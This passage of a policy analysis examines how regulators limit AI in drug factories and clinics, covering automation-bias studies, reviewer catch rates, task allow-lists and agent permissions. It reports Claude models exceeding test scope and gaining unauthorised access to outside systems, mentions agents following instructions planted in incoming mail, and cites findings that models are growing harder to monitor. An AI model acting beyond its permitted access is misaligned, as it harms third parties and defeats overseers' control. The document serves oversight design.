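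However, the draft's limit applies only to critical uses, so a company can still argue that rating deviations is not critical. The inspector's question may also be hard to answer, because a software vendor can add a language model to an existing product in a routine update without making this obvious to the customer.

Definitions are another weak point. The draft's glossary defines twelve terms, but not generative AI or large language model. An engineer can take a language model and replace the part that writes text with one that only chooses minor, major or critical. As Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA defines generative AI as models that generate "derived synthetic content", which hardly describes a choice among three labels. Yet the altered model would keep most of what the original learned and be nearly as hard to explain.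 Regulators also disagree about how to classify language models. The drug draft groups them with probabilistic models, while EASA classifies them as hybrid AI. A rule that depends on such categories may need rewriting as the models change.

A limit based on the type of technology can also exclude a design that makes patients safer. Suppose the factory has 1,000 deviations a year, 20 of which should be rated critical, and staff rate 4 of those 20 too low. The company adds a language model as a second reader, which can send a report back for another look but can't rate reports or close cases. If it sends back half of the underrated reports and 5 percent of the 980 that were never critical, staff re-examine 51 reports, about one a week, and have the chance to correct 2 serious mistakes. Patients gain as long as staff rate as carefully as they did before. The draft would probably still exclude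 this second reader, because it is a language model with a part in a critical decision.

### Limits by use

Under a limit by use, the company could present its evidence for the second reader, and the inspector could accept it. The limit would also still apply if the technology changed. Too high a dose harms the patient in the same way whether a language model, a simple formula or a tired doctor chose it. According to Innolitics, the FDA states this principle in its paper: the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

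The weakness of this approach is that the company declares the software's purpose, but people may use the output for something else. Suppose the clinic buys the summarising agent for its paperwork. Over six weeks, the patient had two night-time readings of 58 and 61 milligrams per decilitre, which are dangerously low. The agent's summary leaves them out and reports only that her morning readings averaged 150. The doctor, who has ten minutes, reads the summary and raises the patient's insulin dose. The omission has contributed to a wrong dose, but the software may never have needed FDA review because its declared purpose was documentation.

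The drug draft handles the equivalent case better. It treats a use as critical if it affects the reliability of required records, so a language model would not be allowed to write the summary that the factory's decision depended on.

Regulators could correct much of this by classifying a product by how people will foreseeably use its output. Crowell & Moring already advise companies to reassess documentation tools that also generate clinical content. But classifying by use would make enforcement even harder, since a regulator would have to find out how busy doctors use a summary, and that may differ between clinics.

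A system's use should determine whether it needs strict control, and its technology should determine what evidence it needs. The second reader could then qualify on evidence that it never lowers a rating and that staff still read carefully. The clinic's summariser would need evidence of how often it omits a low reading, however it is labelled. A ban on a technology is still defensible where regulators have no accepted way to test it, which is roughly the position of the European drug inspectors. Such a ban works best if it names a property that an inspector can check and that explains the danger, rather than just a kind of product, such as "large language model". The limits on learning in use do this, because a model that has changed since its test is no longer the one that passed.

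## How well human review catches AI errors

Human approval makes AI advice safer only to the extent that people catch the AI's mistakes. Regulators rarely specify how well a reviewer must perform, though the proposed European rule for drug factories, draft Annex 22, goes further than most.

### Review in exchange for testing

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 of the draft apply when a model informs a person's decision and the company has tested the model less than it otherwise would. The company must describe the person's responsibility as part of the model's intended use. It must also monitor the person's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process" and keep records of the reviews. Someone may need to check every output under a written procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had.

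The consultant who described the misrated deviations in Pharmaceutical Online calls this a trade. He thinks showing that a person reviews consistently is the harder part, because most teams have far more practice testing software.

The clauses don't set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A company that wants to replace its vial inspectors with a camera has to show that the camera finds at least as many defects as they do. But to show that a reviewer can catch AI errors, the same company might give a regulatory inspector little more than a training attendance sheet. A regulatory inspector who took "consistent performance" seriously would ask how many wrong outputs the reviewer had received and how many of those she had caught.

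### Two failures in drug manufacturing

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records without checking that they were accurate and met the manufacturing rules, according to the FDA's warning letter of 2 April (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The company had also sold products without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the right quality. When investigators pointed this out, the owner replied that she had not known of the requirement because the agent had not told her about it.

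The FDA treated the missing review as a violation of its existing manufacturing rules. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent.

Nobody reviewed Purolea's documents, and nobody at the company knew enough to see what was wrong with them, according to a lawyer quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*. Hubmayr, in *What You're Not Told by AI*, sees the case as automation bias, in which reviewers look less closely at a document because it seems complete and professional. Purolea is weak evidence for that because no reviewer was there to be misled. Investigators also found insects in the building, as well as products that nobody had tested for microbes. The letter was the fourth from the FDA to mention AI, according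 to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

The FDA's remedy, human review of the agent's documents, might not have revealed the missing validation. A reviewer could approve every document without noticing that a step had been skipped. She would need a list of what the rules require, drawn up without the agent's help, to notice the omission.

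At the company with the misrated deviations, an AI tool read each incident report, asked the person who filed it a few questions, and proposed a risk rating and corrective action. The quality team reviewed and approved every rating. Each one looked reasonable, since many deviations at a packaging site are minor. The fault was that the tool never rated anything at that site as high risk, which nobody could see from a single report. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

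### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Purolea's missing validation resembles an error of omission. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. If they are right, telling busy reviewers to be careful will not help much, because other work still competes for their attention.

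Most of the recent measurements come from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer and its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

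The physicians were much less effective at catching the AI's errors. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the decisions. The physicians first answered 48 of these correctly and kept the right answer in 31. In the other 44, both their first and final answers were wrong. Their final answer was therefore right in 31 of the 92 cases, or 34 percent.

Physicians were most likely to be misled when the sources seemed to support the AI. When they thought at least one source backed the AI's wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to switch may have judged the sources more generously. But the result is worrying for any procedure that has reviewers approve an output if its citations look sound.

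*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. Half could see its unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

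Physicians who received flawed AI advice in three cases chose the right diagnosis in 76.1 percent of all their cases, compared with 90.5 percent for physicians who received good advice throughout. If the whole gap arose in the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other.

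Dratsch and colleagues found larger effects in an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The radiologists had no patients in front of them, and few companies would keep a product that was wrong so often. But the sequence of correct suggestions followed by errors is realistic, because a company usually deploys a tool after it has done well for a while.

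*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports better results from a trial in which eight pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI. The AI's help corrected 477 wrong diagnoses, while adopting its wrong answer harmed the diagnosis in only 12 cases, or 0.2 percent. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so it misled pathologists in 10 percent of the cases where it could have. This is still a good result, and it shows that an accurate model does little harm overall even if people sometimes follow its mistakes.

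In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 percent of a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements but change 38 right ones to wrong ones. Under time pressure, these harmful changes were no more frequent, but the pathologists' estimates were less accurate.

Clinicians have also overlooked errors by much older software while treating patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and prescribed unnecessary drugs in 10 percent.

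Physicians in the skin study caught a third of the AI's errors, while clinicians reading heart traces caught about three-quarters. A company therefore can't rely on a catch rate from a published study and has to measure its own. The rates may vary partly because some outputs are harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as checking gets harder. The task also matters, because the clinicians in these experiments were mostly trying to solve a case, whereas a quality reviewer looks for errors. She may be more suspicious than they were, but she may also know the case less well because she never worked through it.

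### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers need some of the skill that the AI is taking over, and they may lose it if they stop practising. The best-known evidence is a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Four clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

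The software may not have caused the fall. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. One expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the software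 and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The trial was large enough to make a lasting drop as big as the one in the Polish study unlikely among experienced doctors, though it used a different measure and could have missed a smaller drop.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less attentive only during periods when they use AI in their other examinations, and recover once they stop using it. A reviewer who works with AI every day would have no chance to recover, so her situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors. Both studies concern spotting growths on a screen, so they are only indirect evidence about people who check text.

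### More output for each reviewer

People may also catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves, because they have more to read and find errors less often. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a year, 2 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors. The reviewers would miss 4 of the 20 wrong outputs.

The vendor then improves the model until only 0.2 percent of its outputs are wrong, and the company uses it for 10,000 outputs a year. There are still 20 wrong outputs, but now only one output in 500 is wrong. If the company hasn't hired more reviewers, the reviewers have a tenth as much time for each output. Suppose they now catch half the errors, so 10 get through.

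| | Old model, 1,000 outputs | Better model, 10,000 outputs | Better model, still 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Share caught | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Errors that get through, per 1,000 outputs | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrections, per 1,000 outputs | 16 | 1 | 1 |

The model is ten times more accurate, but more than twice as many errors get past review, although each output is only a quarter as likely as before to contain an uncaught error. If people used to do the other 9,000 tasks and made more than one uncaught error per 1,000, the change reduces harm overall. But if the company took on those tasks only because AI made them cheap, the change adds errors.

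The company's records show only the corrections, which fell from 16 per 1,000 outputs to 1. A manager might conclude that the model's error rate had fallen to a sixteenth of what it was, when it had fallen to a tenth and the reviewers were catching a smaller share of the errors. If the reviewers stopped reading altogether, the records would contain no corrections, however many errors the model made.

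The figures in this example are assumptions, and a study of a software company offers evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that overloaded reviewers miss many more faults. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 code changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of changes, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a person's written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. If reviewers had been missing many more faults, developers should have had to undo a larger share of changes later, but that share did not rise.

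One possible explanation is that automated AI review caught the errors, since the share of changes that received it rose from about 19 to 84 percent over the same period. Some faults may also have gone unnoticed, because developers undo a change only when they know something is wrong with it. The researchers caution that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but could not rule out some harm to it, and their data don't show that a quick human approval catches many errors.

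The result also may not carry over to drug factories and hospitals, where a mistake can't be undone once a patient has swallowed the tablet. Software companies can often reverse a bad change within minutes.

Review has also become less common in some software development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI, and that share held steady. Among the most automated contributors, whom the study calls "fleet operators", the share fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, to below 30 percent.

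### Planting errors

A company can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting known errors in the material she reviews. To show with 95 percent confidence that she catches at least 80 percent of errors, it could plant 14 and require her to find them all (0.8^14 ≈ 0.044), by the same calculation as for the vials. But a reviewer who catches 90 percent would fail that test more than three-quarters of the time. If the company planted 100 errors and allowed up to 13 misses, she would pass about 88 percent of the time. At two errors a week, the 100-error test would take about a year.

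Waiting for real errors to measure how well human review works would be impractical. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, it would take 50,000 outputs on average to get 100 errors, and nobody would know which outputs contained them.

Drug makers already test people in a similar way. In a media fill, operators run a sterile production line with a nutrient medium in place of the drug, and any microbes they let in will grow. Drapeau notes that this tests the people and the process together, and proposes the same approach for AI review. A company could check, under realistic time pressure, whether a reviewer notices an invented reference, an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation, or an altered fact. The results would give an inspector evidence of the "consistent performance" that clause 3.3 calls for.

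Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because they find errors more often. The company has to keep any planted error the reviewer misses out of real records, for instance by withdrawing it automatically or running the test on copies. A company can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. The company with the packaging site would probably not have planted a rating that was too low for that site, because nobody knew the tool had this weakness.

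### Looking at results together

Comparing results across sites, products or shifts can reveal errors that nobody would think to plant. Suppose other factories rate 10 percent of their deviations as high risk. A site with the same true rate would go five deviations without a high rating 59 percent of the time, so a reviewer would have no reason to be suspicious. It would go 40 without one only about 1.5 percent of the time, so a run that long is a good reason to reread the reports. It isn't proof of a fault, because a packaging site may really have fewer serious deviations.

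The draft annex requires a check for drift in the inputs of the models it allows. Such a check could have flagged the packaging reports before the tool rated many of them.

Trends are of little use for catching rare, isolated errors, such as a summary that omits one contaminated vial. They also take time to appear, and by then every earlier wrong rating has had its effect.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

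A reviewer can also record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance but does not remove it. The physicians in the skin study answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted.

A stricter procedure would lock the first answer and send every disagreement to a second person. In the skin study, this would have caught all 48 of those cases. It would have been less reliable in the 44 cases where the physician and the AI were both wrong, because nobody would have noticed if they had chosen the same wrong answer. It would also have sent at least 219 of the 736 decisions, or 30 percent, to a second person, and the first reviewer would have done the whole task herself. A company could justify that much work for a few decisions where an error would do great harm, but hardly for every deviation report.

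*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors working with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Where that is true, human review adds little accuracy on average, and the case for it depends on the particular errors that people can catch and the AI can't.

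### Making outputs easier to check

Having an AI explain its answers may not help people judge them, though companies often propose it. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss, according to *From model failure to system harm*.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that an explanation helps when it makes checking an answer much easier than working it out. Suppose a language model reads a loan applicant's payslip and records the monthly income as $1,400 instead of $4,100. A bank officer can spot the error in seconds if she sees the recorded figure next to a picture of the payslip with the income outlined. A fluent paragraph about the applicant's finances would not let her make that comparison.

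### Qualifying a reviewer for one system and one task

Drapeau's proposal to qualify each reviewer for one version of one system and one task fits the evidence better than general training in AI. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of general training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Since everyone in the trial had the training, it can't show how much the training helped. Knowledge of the task seems to matter more. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices, and anyone who knew the basic rules of drug manufacturing would have asked Purolea for its process validation.

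It is not yet known whether such a qualification would raise catch rates, and repeating it after every material update from the vendor could be expensive. A factory with ten reviewers and four such updates a year would need 40 tests a year, or 4,000 planted errors at 100 per test. It could save money by giving the reviewing to two or three specialists, or by paying the vendor to keep one version running longer.

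## Whether task-based limits hold when AI agents act on their own

An allow-list of tasks can be enough for a model that only produces text, because the text has no effect until a person or a program uses it. An AI agent may search files, change records and send messages while working on a task, so a company also has to limit what the agent can access and do. With those limits, an allow-list works fairly well for agents.

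### What agents can do and what official texts cover

Current agents can use tools, browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI warns that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task.

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies advanced agents, reported results for Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though the tests weren't hard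 enough to establish the limit of the model's abilities.

Newer models have come out since. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure. These tests cover programming and research, so they don't show how often an agent would misrate a deviation in a drug factory. But they suggest that a company can't assume an agent is unable to do something just because nobody has seen it do so.

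Draft Annex 22 never uses the word "agent", but its general limits would keep most agents out of critical uses. Drapeau points out that an agent counts as probabilistic if it might take a different path through the same task each time it runs. For non-critical work, however, the draft doesn't help manufacturers decide which files an agent may open or which programs it may run.

In its discussion paper on medical devices, the FDA asks for comments on AI agents. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency wants to know whether agents' multi-step actions, use of outside tools and fewer opportunities for human review call for additional evaluation or oversight. In US banking, the OCC's framework for examiners covers agents' permissions but sets no requirements.

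Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework for organisations in any industry in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework advises organisations to choose suitable uses, limit each agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and require human approval at set checkpoints. It also recommends testing agents, restricting them to a list of permitted services, and training the people who use them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

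The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the framework, published version 1.5 in May. In October the government said that existing guidelines apply to agents and that it was reviewing its safeguards (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). A week later the authority added a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026).

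### The case for an allow-list

A company that uses an allow-list doesn't have to trust the model, which is an advantage because even specialists can't yet establish that an advanced model is trustworthy.

In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They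 called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. The review also concerns catastrophic harm, which is far more serious than a misrated deviation. But the same reasoning applies to a factory. If an agent has been safe because it couldn't do much, its good record will not protect the company after the vendor installs a more capable model. An allow-list still offers protection, as long as the agent can't act outside it.

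The list also limits the harm an agent can do when it is wrong. If an agent can only book rooms for training days, its worst mistake is a double booking, so the company doesn't have to predict how the agent will fail.

An allow-list is also easier to widen than to narrow. A factory can start by letting an agent book rooms and add document searches a year later, when it has evidence that the agent does them well. But if it lets the agent rate deviations from the start, it may dismiss the staff who used to rate them and have nobody to take the work back if the agent proves unreliable.

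### When a minor task feeds a critical decision

An agent's tasks are hard to keep apart because each step uses what an earlier step produced. Suppose a drug factory classes searches of old deviation reports as non-critical and lets an agent do them. After a filling room runs too warm, the agent searches 400 closed reports and returns five similar ones, but misses a sixth in which the same cooling unit failed. The investigator reads the five, concludes that the event was isolated, and rates it minor. The search helped determine that rating even though the factory had classed it as non-critical.

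The best answer is to classify the whole workflow, as Drapeau argues, again using the media fill as his model. He also distinguishes an agent that retrieves related deviations for a human investigator from one that determines the probable cause, because evidence that an agent can do the first doesn't show it can do the second. He is right about the evidence, but the cooling unit case shows that retrieval alone can decide the outcome.

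To classify a workflow, a company could trace each of the agent's outputs to the decisions it feeds, and treat the output as critical if any of those decisions is. Applied strictly, this rule would make almost every output critical, since even the training schedule affects who is competent to work in the filling room.

A sensible place to stop is where someone would notice the error before it affected the decision. If the investigator also looks up the cooling unit's maintenance history, she will find the earlier failure, and the agent's search is only an aid. If she sees only the five reports, the search is part of the rating and the factory should treat it as critical. An inspector can tell which case applies by asking her what she looked at.

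Task-based limits assume that the company knows the workflow. An agent that can choose among four tools at each of five steps has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, and nobody will classify them all. According to Withers' *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems*, the framework addresses this by having organisations write procedures that the agent must follow instead of defining every step itself. This makes the agent less flexible. It can't improvise when a file is missing, for example, but in critical work it should probably stop and ask anyway.

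### How errors compound over many steps

An agent has more chances to make an error on a long task. If each of 20 steps has a 99 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the agent gets all 20 right about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818).

| Steps | All correct, at 99% per step | All correct, at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

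To complete 20 steps correctly 99 percent of the time, the agent could get each step wrong only about once in 2,000 attempts. This is a problem for any allow-list whose tasks a company has tested one at a time, because 20 tasks that each passed at 99 percent could form a process that fails almost one time in five.

The calculation is too pessimistic for some agents. An agent that gets an error message may notice its mistake and try again. Errors may also cluster in a few runs. If 1 percent of reports are in Danish, and the agent fails at every step on those but makes no errors on the others, it makes an error in 1 percent of steps, but 99 percent of its runs are perfect.

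Checkpoints can recover much of the loss. Suppose a company stops the agent after every fifth step and checks the work, which adds four reviews to each task. Each block of five steps has about a 4.9 percent chance of containing an error. If the check catches 90 percent of the faulty blocks and someone corrects them, the full task succeeds about 98 percent of the time. If it catches only a third, roughly the rate the physicians in the skin study achieved when the AI was wrong, the full task succeeds about 88 percent of the time.

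Checks that a simple program can run are therefore valuable. When an agent reads an airline's maintenance task cards, for example, a program can confirm that the agent received 60 cards and accounted for all of them. It can also reject a date in the future or a part number that doesn't exist, but it can't check whether the agent understood a mechanic's note.

The faults METR observed, misread instructions and poor choices of what to measure, are harder to catch this way. A quality manager might ask an agent to review all deviations since "the last inspection", meaning the regulator's. If the agent takes this to mean the company's own internal inspection six months later, its report will leave out half a year of deviations, even if it searches, counts and summarises without a mistake. Someone who checks each step against the one before will approve every step. Running the agent again may not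 help, because it may misread the request in the same way.

The most useful checkpoint for such a mistake is at the start, when the agent could state the dates it is about to search and the manager could correct them in a few seconds. Another checkpoint belongs just before any action that the company can't undo.

### What an agent can reach

A company may list summarising customer records as an agent's only task, while the agent's account also lets it edit, email and delete them.

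A description of a task won't confine an AI agent that has the means to go beyond it, as AISI's own tests show. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards against hacking were switched off, so the test is poor evidence of how often an office agent would stray. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run.

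In four other incidents, Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but that limit was not technically enforced. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, from January, only in August. Other companies that rely on reading logs afterwards could also learn of a problem months late.

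The remedy is to enforce the limits in software outside the model. Version 1.5 of Singapore's agentic AI guidance recommends giving agents the fewest permissions they need and having a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. A summarising agent, for example, would get an account that can read one folder and do nothing else.

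Unlike the model, access controls are deterministic software, so a company can validate them in the traditional way. A tester logs in with the agent's account and tries to open a forbidden folder, edit a record, send an email and reach an outside website. Every attempt should fail. This test might have revealed the misconfigured internet connection before any model used it.

Companies also need to consider permissions in combination. An agent may be safe if it can only read customer files or only send email, but one that can do both could send a customer's file to a stranger, either by mistake or because it treated a sentence in an incoming letter as an instruction. Giving an agent three tools instead of 12 reduces the number of possible pairs to consider from 66 to three.

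Some actions need a person's approval even if they are part of the agent's task, because they are hard or impossible to reverse. Examples are sending money abroad, releasing a batch of medicine and sending a patient advice about a dose. A company can make other actions reversible. The agent's "delete" command could move a file to an archive for 30 days, and its changes to a database could wait in a queue until a fixed program has checked them. UpDoc's insulin app also puts fixed software between the language model and the dose.

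Such checks work best when a simple rule, such as the boundary that confines a drone, separates safe actions from dangerous ones. A program can block any payment above $1,000, but it also has to limit the total, or the agent could send $100,000 in 100 payments. No comparable rule detects a summary that fails to mention a contaminated vial.

A company also cannot count on monitoring to make up for loose permissions, because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

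### When approval becomes a habit

If an agent needs approval for many of its actions, people may stop reading the requests. The best field data on this come from a February 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions, many of them with its programming agent, Claude Code. Claude Code users must approve each action by default, according to The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

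Many users let AI agents act without approving each action. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and that the share exceeds 40 percent by 750 sessions. The longest unattended runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The median run lasted about 45 seconds and changed little, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study.

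Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They may have switched from approving every action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes these users as interrupting when something seems unusual. But the data don't show how many errors they missed.

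Resilient Cyber also reports that 93 percent of permission requests are approved. That rate could mean that people approve requests without checking them, or that 93 percent of the requests were fine. A company can find out which only by planting requests that a careful person would refuse.

The number of approval requests is a more direct problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If the agent asked for approval every two minutes, a user would get 600 requests a week. Reviewing them in two hours a week would leave 12 seconds for each. If 12 of the actions were irreversible and only those needed approval, the user would have ten minutes for each.

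In its framework, the Singapore authority IMDA advises organisations to require approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether human oversight still works. According to Withers, the framework also suggests including context in each approval request. An engineer who sees "Update table 7?" will probably click yes, but she might refuse if the request read "Move the due date of 212 brake inspections from March to June".

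An audit could also record how long each approval took. If a manager approves a three-page change in two seconds, he hasn't read it. The company, rather than the user, should decide whether approval is required. Programmers can choose automatic approval for convenience, but a bank officer should not be able to do so for payments.

Anthropic drew a different lesson for policy in *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026). It found that most of the agents' actions were low-risk, though some were in healthcare and finance, and it urged policymakers to make sure people can intervene rather than impose rigid controls. Anthropic sells the agents, so it has an interest in fewer controls. Its data also come largely from programming, where people can often undo a mistake. The advice is sensible for most office work, but for an insulin pump or an overseas payment, intervention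 may come too late, and a rigid control is what protects the patient or customer.

### When the model is better than its checker

Keeping a capable model out of a task can also cause harm. In the earlier example of the factory with 1,000 deviations a year, staff underrated 4 of the 20 that should have been rated critical. If an agent would have underrated only one, excluding it means that three more critical deviations go without a proper investigation each year.

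Human review can also make a better model's results worse. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects 10 of those but changes 15 of the 980 right decisions to wrong ones. That leaves 25 errors, five more than without her review. If she corrects 10 errors, her review increases the total once she overrules more than 10 right decisions, or about 1 percent of them.

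The Anthropic study concluded that the freedom people give models lags behind what the models can handle. That is a claim about ability, and a company would also need to know how often the agent fails at its own task. It can find out with a shadow trial on real cases and then widen the agent's authority in stages. Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework also calls for gradual rollouts and continued testing. For the ratings, the stages might be:

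| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Rates deviations, but staff don't see the ratings | It underrates fewer serious deviations than staff do |
| Advice | Shows its rating after staff have recorded theirs | Final ratings improve, and staff still catch planted errors |
| Limited action | Files minor ratings, which staff can reverse for 24 hours | Experts who re-rate a sample find fewer errors than staff used to make |
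| Wider action | Files all ratings except those that a fixed rule sends to a person | Samples stay within the limit, or the agent loses this authority |

Draft Annex 22 would currently keep a language model from moving past the shadow stage, because from the advice stage on, staff would use its output in a critical decision.

A shadow trial could take the factory about three years. To show that the agent recognises at least 95 percent of serious deviations, the agent would have to recognise 59 in a row, and the factory has about 20 a year. By then the vendor will probably have replaced the model. The factory could instead run the agent on five years of closed reports, which would include about 100 serious deviations. Experts would first have to re-rate those reports, because staff got some of the original ratings wrong. The factory would also have to hide the original ratings from the agent.

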